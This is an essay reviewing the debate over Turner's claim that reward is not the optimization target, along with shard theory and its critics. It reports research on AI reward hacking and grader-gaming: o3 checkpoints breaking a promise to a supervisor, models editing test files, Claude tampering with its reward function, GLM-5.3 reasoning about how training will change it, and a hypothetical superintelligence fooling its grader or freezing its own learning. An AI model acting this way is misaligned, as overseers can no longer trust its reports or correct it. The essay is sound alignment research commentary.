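The argument came up again under a post by John Wentworth about people who confuse what a language model writes with what is true of the model. In January 2025 a reviewer of that post cited Turner's claim about reward as a similar correction. A commenter replied that the claim covered only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, and called Turner's essay harmful. The commenter said that reward is the target for humans and language models, and that this is why Claude reward hacks. The reviewer settled on the weaker position that reward is only sometimes the target.

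Turner responded to this line of criticism in an essay of 19 December 2025. He argued that people use "reward hacking" for two things. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected test answers into its code instead of solving the problem. In reward optimization, it pursues the reward signal itself, and might rewrite the code that calculates it. Turner said the hacking seen so far was almost all specification gaming, which his 2022 post was not about. He admitted that he had nearly conceded the point, and had drafted a post saying some of his predictions had failed.

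Turner's main evidence was an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged Claude to tamper with its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. That is good evidence against a strong motivation to tamper, but a model can also pursue reward without tampering, by choosing whatever it expects to score well. Turner acknowledged that nobody had a reliable test for this kind of reward-seeking.

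The distinction also doesn't fit well with Turner's 2022 definition. A model that writes in the test answers gets reward without doing the task, and Turner had said that a reward optimizer needn't represent reward at all. The hacking examples don't show whether the same model would do the task properly whenever it could, even for no reward.

Turner conceded that reward optimisation was more likely than he had believed in 2022. He had assumed that an agent would form other values long before it had any concept of reward. But language models learn about reward from text before RL begins, so RL can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. That text also describes clever AIs as seeking reward, and the models may imitate the stereotype. He now thought it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward.

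Turner still predicted that ordinary RL would not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a published result would have to show an RL-trained system choosing reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without instructions to do so or demonstrations of it. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal.

### Experiments on trained models

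In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety lab Apollo Research came close to testing the choice in Turner's definition. A model trying to please its grader and a model trying to do what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

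For each belief, they generated about 4,600 fake documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. One set might describe a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones. The researchers trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then compared the code the two copies wrote. The documents described only what people and graders prefer, so the models had no examples of AI behaviour to copy.

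They checked the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, except that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

The researchers then studied checkpoints (saved versions) from the RL run behind OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly on average. Preferences between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. In a separate test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

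| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The 9% figure is less alarming than the 87% figure but more relevant to Turner's claim. In the 9% condition, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint usually kept its promise and left the task undone, apparently because it predicted that the grader would approve. This is close to choosing reward over finishing the task when the two conflict.

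Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The fake documents never mentioned editing tests. Turner is right that specification gaming and reward optimisation differ, but this result suggests that training a model to game specifications can make it follow the grader's preferences more closely.

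The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and training on fake documents may have changed the models in other ways. The measure also counts models that please the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. The experiment didn't require any model to tamper with its reward signal, so it doesn't meet Turner's conditions for proving his 2025 prediction wrong. But it is evidence against his 2022 expectation that reward would be at most a weak, secondary motive, at least for models that have had a lot of RL and no safety training.

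*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, unprompted, whether training will reinforce what it is about to do. It sometimes reasons that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later, and takes this into account, even in test environments with no mention of training.

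Turner's rubbish robot reasoned similarly when it left the button alone, treating reward as something that would change it. In the examples that Højmark and Newman describe, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but they warn that a model could protect bad goals the same way. Their best guess, which fits Turner's argument less well, is that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during RL, along with elaborate reasoning about how the model was being tested and graded. OpenAI had found so much reasoning of that kind late in one RL run that its researchers sometimes struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

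## The shard theory posts

Turner argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. If so, a mind's values should be the combined result of those strengthened thoughts. In *Shard Theory*, a sequence of posts that began in July 2022, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) tried to work out what those values are in people and what they might be in AI systems. The sequence includes *Reward is not the optimization target*.

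### From juice to values

The central post, *The shard theory of human values*, makes three assumptions about the brain. First, the fine wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out close to random, so genes can't put detailed values there directly. Second, the brain learns a model of the world by predicting what its senses will report. Third, the brain does reinforcement learning. When simple inborn circuits respond to something like the taste of sugar, the brain strengthens the thoughts that came just before.

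Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a pouch of juice. The baby happens to drink some, the sugar triggers reward, and the brain strengthens an influence on behaviour like "if there's a juice pouch in front of me, reach for it". At first this influence works only when the pouch is in view. As the baby's model of the world improves, the baby knows that the pouch is still there after looking away, and turns round to get it. Eventually the child can plan a trip to another room for juice. Pope and Turner call the collection of influences that juice has strengthened a juice-shard. Shards are active only in some situations, and most are not agents with their own model of the world.

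When several shards are active, they "bid" on the plans the child is considering. The juice-shard bids for plans that the child's world model predicts will lead to juice, in the way that got juice before. If another shard favours staying near a parent, both shards will support a plan that gets juice and keeps the child near the parent. Pope and Turner expect shards that can influence long-term planning to gain control over time, because they can steer the child away from experiences that would weaken them.

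*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) is a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was then a postdoc. It gives an example from later in life, in which a friend's smile triggers reward and strengthens a friendship-shard.

In *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*, Pope and Turner argue that researchers should find out how people developed human-compatible values before inventing an alignment method from scratch, because people are the only general intelligences known to have developed them. For example, people still care about their families after learning that families are made of atoms, and alignment researchers have long worried that an AI system's goals wouldn't survive a similar change in its understanding of the world. When Daniel Filan interviewed Pope for AXRP (2023), an alignment podcast, he introduced shard theory as a perspective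 on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

One commenter thought the human evidence might not transfer, because people live among others of roughly equal power who reward cooperation and punish cheating, and a much more powerful system wouldn't. A defender of the theory replied that developers have total control over what they reinforce, which gives them far more influence over an AI system than society has over a child. The commenter answered that developers can reinforce only what they notice, and mentioned a robot hand whose trainers unknowingly rewarded it for moving in front of the camera so that it looked as if it were holding an object.

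### Against inner and outer alignment

Alignment researchers often divide their problem into outer alignment, specifying a training objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment, getting the trained system to pursue that objective. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner argues against a strategy based on this division, in which the designer writes an objective that a very capable system could safely maximise, trains the system on it, and makes sure the system cares about nothing else.

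Suppose a system's only objective is to maximize the number of diamonds a very intelligent person would expect its plan to produce. The system will make diamonds if it has no other way to get a high number, but a plan that fools the person works just as well. Turner was 95% confident that objectives of this kind would contain such errors for a superintelligent system to exploit. The designer would have built a system that tries to trick its grader, and would then need a grader that no superintelligence could trick. Nobody knows how to write one, even for a task as simple as copying a strawberry and then stopping.

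Turner proposes giving up on the perfect grader and building a system that cares about diamonds. He compares the loss function, the formula that scores a network's errors during training, to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, because this helps the dog learn to stand, even though the trainer doesn't value lifted paws themselves.

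On this view, early training matters most. A superintelligent system could secretly set its own learning rate to zero if it didn't want to change, or choose its own rewards if it did. Designers therefore have to instil good values before the system becomes superintelligent, while Turner thinks supervision is easier, though still hard. They don't need to know how to score a superintelligent system's plans for a high-tech factory.

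He also argues that human values don't come from inner alignment. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't trying to trigger his brain's reward circuits. Past rewards helped form his loyalty to his friends, and that loyalty now leads him to give up any future reward. As an example of a person who did pursue reward, Turner describes a woman who had an electrode in her brain for chronic pain. Pressing its button also gave her intense pleasure, and over two years she neglected her family and her health to keep pressing it. Turner uses the case to show that human reward circuits would make a terrible objective. It also shows that a person with direct access to reward can come to pursue it, which fits less well with his wider view.

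Turner estimated how strongly the human evidence counts against inner alignment. He would expect human values to be more likely to have arisen through inner alignment if it were a good way to produce human-compatible values. He put the strength of the evidence at about one bit, which doubles the odds against inner alignment and would lower a 50% credence in the approach to 33%. That is a reasonable update from a single species, but it is much milder than the essay's claim that such approaches are "doomed", which therefore depends mostly on his argument about exploitable graders.

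Paul Christiano had described the strategy as producing a system that does no optimisation beyond pursuing the objective, which Turner thought was unnecessary. A person who likes both apples and bananas can buy both on one trip to the shop, and an AI system with many values could likewise choose plans that serve several of them. If protecting people were one of its stronger values, people might survive even if its other values were strange. Turner admitted that a weak value might not last. Someone with a narrow fear of spiders may decide the fear is silly and go to therapy to remove it, and an AI system might similarly remove a weak concern for people.

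Turner accepted some ordinary uses of the frame his essay criticises. He was happy to reward a chess program simply for winning, because a chess program can see the whole board and a computer can check the result. He also agreed that, all else being equal, developers should reward good behaviour and penalise bad behaviour.

A commenter doubted that Turner could do without a reliable grader, because a system in training keeps meeting situations that its designers didn't foresee, and the reward has to track the right thing in those too. If the system hides a diamond from the evaluator and loses reward for being near it, training teaches the wrong lesson. Turner disagreed, and asked why making the reward function more robust should be the natural solution. The commenter's argument is stronger. A grader doesn't have to withstand attacks from a superintelligence to be useful, but its ordinary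 mistakes still shape what the system learns. OpenAI's o3 model sided more strongly with its grader as RL went on, which suggests that those mistakes can matter a great deal.

### What the reviewers made of it

The main writer at Rational Animations, which makes animated videos about AI and other subjects, wrote the review praising "loss as chisel" under the username Writer. He couldn't argue with the idea, though it didn't sound new to him, and thought that on its own it "justifies trying to break out of the inner/outer alignment frame". It helped him imagine a successful AI system that was neither inner nor outer aligned. He was less sure about shard theory, which he said some people considered a dead end, and didn't know whether he agreed with the essay's overall thesis. He had planned to cover inner and outer alignment in depth on the channel, but the essay made him want to cover alternatives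 too.

Another reviewer called the essay one of the best explanations of what was wrong with the approach of Eliezer Yudkowsky and his associates. Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone. A dissenting reader accepted that robust grading is extremely hard and that loss doesn't directly determine a system's goals, but thought this made alignment harder, because designers who can't write their goal into the objective have even less control over the resulting system. Turner doesn't really answer this. He shows that one way of building a safe system won't work, and hopes that the process he prefers will be easier to control.

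Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, wrote the most critical review of *The shard theory of human values*. He thought most of its claims were at least roughly true, and credited it with getting some people at AI labs to think about the mathematical structure of human values. But he said almost none of the true claims were original. Most were already in the literature on predictive processing, which explains the brain as a system that constantly predicts its own inputs, or in work that models a mind as several agents. He thought the new vocabulary made that research harder for alignment researchers to find, and that LessWrong rewarded people for reinventing ideas under new names.

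A commenter had noticed a similar overlap with neuroscience but took it as independent support for shard theory. In the lamprey, a primitive fish, separate brain regions put in "bids" for actions such as fleeing or mating, and another region selects the strongest. This is some support for the idea of bidding, but it also supports Kulveit's complaint, because neuroscientists had already described the mechanism.

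Kulveit thought the theory's new claims were mostly confused, including the claim that genes can't access learned values, which Turner had defended in the post that came 146th. Evolution built circuits for regulating hunger, temperature and much else long before the cortex existed. Kulveit argued that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from those circuits, which lets genes influence the values it learns. Other readers pointed out that political attitudes are partly heritable. In a reply that answered the point about heritability but not Kulveit's mechanism, Turner said that mathematical ability is heritable too and probably isn't hard-coded either, since genes can affect how a brain region learns without specifying what it learns.

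### Two posts that changed places

In *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, RobertM (2023) listed the twenty leading posts after nominations. *The shard theory of human values* was 15th, and *Inner and outer alignment* was not on the list. In the final vote, *Inner and outer alignment* finished 13th and *The shard theory of human values* finished 49th.

The drop of 34 places is the largest for any of the twenty posts, but *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* shows that all six posts from 14th to 19th on the early list fell by at least 11 places. Posts in the lower part of an early list have often had some luck, so part of the fall is to be expected.

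The reviews suggest other reasons. The reviewer who praised the essay's criticism of Yudkowsky had at first struggled to decide which post explained shard theory best, but after rereading them chose *Inner and outer alignment* as the most important because it explained the theory's implications for alignment research. If other voters did the same, they would have moved points from one post to the other. Kulveit's review also gave voters a reason to mark the original post down even if they agreed with it. Neither review shows how many people changed their votes.

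### Diamonds and missing details

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner tried to show how shard theory could guide training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had posed the problem of building an AI system that reliably maximises the amount of diamond in the universe. Turner relaxed this to building one that makes a lot of diamonds. In his story, developers reward a system early in training for approaching diamonds, and it forms a diamond-shard. Once the system understands its own situation, it protects that shard from further change.

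Nate Soares of MIRI replied in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem*. He summarised the plan as training the system around diamonds and hoping that "at least some care-about-diamonds makes it across the gap". He doubted that the system would form a diamond-shard at all. Even if it did, he argued, it would also pick up fragments of whatever went along with diamonds in training, perhaps a certain sparkle or shape. A very capable system looking for the best way to satisfy all those fragments would probably fill the universe with something other than diamond.

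Turner more or less agrees with Soares on MIRI's original problem. In *Inner and outer alignment* he wrote that it would be very hard to produce a system with a single dominant desire to maximise diamonds, because he expects values to be complex by default. They differ over what a system with mixed values does as it becomes more capable. Soares expects it to find some extreme outcome that suits its values and nobody else's, while Turner expects its values to compromise, as a person's do. Shard theory has no worked-out account of that later stage, so it can't rule out Soares's outcome.

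Richard Ngo similarly complained that supporters of shard theory were so keen to reject the picture of a perfectly rational agent that they neglected the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Turner has said that he sees the theory as being about how intelligence and agency develop out of smaller parts. The posts claim that shards that plan ahead will gain control, but don't specify how many will survive or on what terms.

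Lawrence Chan's *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* broke the theory into claims that people could accept or reject separately. Two of them are in tension. One is that a system's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences, and another is that developers can reliably shape its final values through the schedule of rewards. If small early differences lead to very different values, developers need precise knowledge of how training works, which nobody has.

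Another critic pointed to gaps in an example plan based on shard theory, and said it wasn't clear that the theory's problems were any easier than inner and outer alignment. Turner strongly disagreed with that comparison, saying that inner and outer alignment go against the natural tendencies of minds and shard theory doesn't. But the critic's doubt seems fair, because Turner's evidence about those tendencies comes mainly from people and, by his own estimate, is worth about one bit.

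### The maze experiments

In *Shard Theory: An Overview*, David Udell describes shard theory as a research programme on how an agent's reward history relates to the values it learns. He says the theory makes predictions about both people and RL systems. For instance, it predicts that a trained network will pursue different goals in different situations, and that these goals will be things that accompanied reward in training.

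The best-known test used a network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), Turner and several colleagues looked inside the network to find out why.

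They found eleven channels, or grids of internal numbers, that tracked where the cheese was. By changing a single number in one of them, they could often draw the mouse towards a square of their choice. They also ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and recorded the difference in its internal activity. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the mouse behave much as if the cheese weren't there, while adding it did little. When they weakened the network's pull towards the cheese, its pull towards the corner remained.

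These results fit shard theory well, since the network had more than one goal and the researchers could interfere with one while leaving the other in place. But the network was small, and other theories also allow a system to learn several goals. The experiments show that something like shards can exist in a network. Because they began after training had finished, they provide much less evidence about how a schedule of rewards produces shards, which alignment researchers would need to know.

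That matters for a test Turner set himself in *Inner and outer alignment*. He said he would become more pessimistic if, within about a year, he hadn't confirmed by experiment some insights he would have missed without the idea of loss as a chisel. The maze study came out within the year, and its cheese vector led to the work on steering GPT-2-XL that placed 18th in the 2023 Review. Both are about controlling an already trained network, so it is hard to count either as a clear pass.

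Turner's *shard theory confirmed* jokingly announces that a language model contains exactly 46 shards. The joke is a pun, since engineers also use "shards" for the files that store a large model. Even in that post, Turner described the maze result cautiously, as parts of the circuit for "a cheese-shard".

Evidence from people is mixed. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a particular cue. But the theory doesn't address top-down influences, which may make learning less local than it suggests. For example, a person's general beliefs about themselves might affect how they respond in many situations.

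### What Turner and Pope said later

After the 2022 Review, Turner said that more people had appreciated the shard theory posts than he had realised. He had grown sick of posting on LessWrong and had decided to "just get results empirically". *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, originally an appendix to *Inner and outer alignment*, included a line in which Turner said he agreed with most of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, the post that won the 2022 vote. He struck out that line in 2024.

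Turner was still developing the theory in 2024, when he proposed a more exact definition in a short post. Under this definition, a policy has shards if it contains at least two circuits that motivate it and can become active independently. People qualify because they can want food and want to see their parents at the same time, and the maze network qualifies because it has separate pulls towards the cheese and the corner. A program that searches for the move with the highest score does not qualify. The definition gives researchers something to look for inside a network, though it leaves out the original claim that past rewards created the circuits.

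Turner's 2025 concession about reward complicates that claim for language models. If a model learns about reward-seeking from text before RL begins, its history of rewards can't fully explain its values. Pope's last long public discussion of shard theory appears to be the AXRP interview of June 2023, so the later revisions are Turner's alone.
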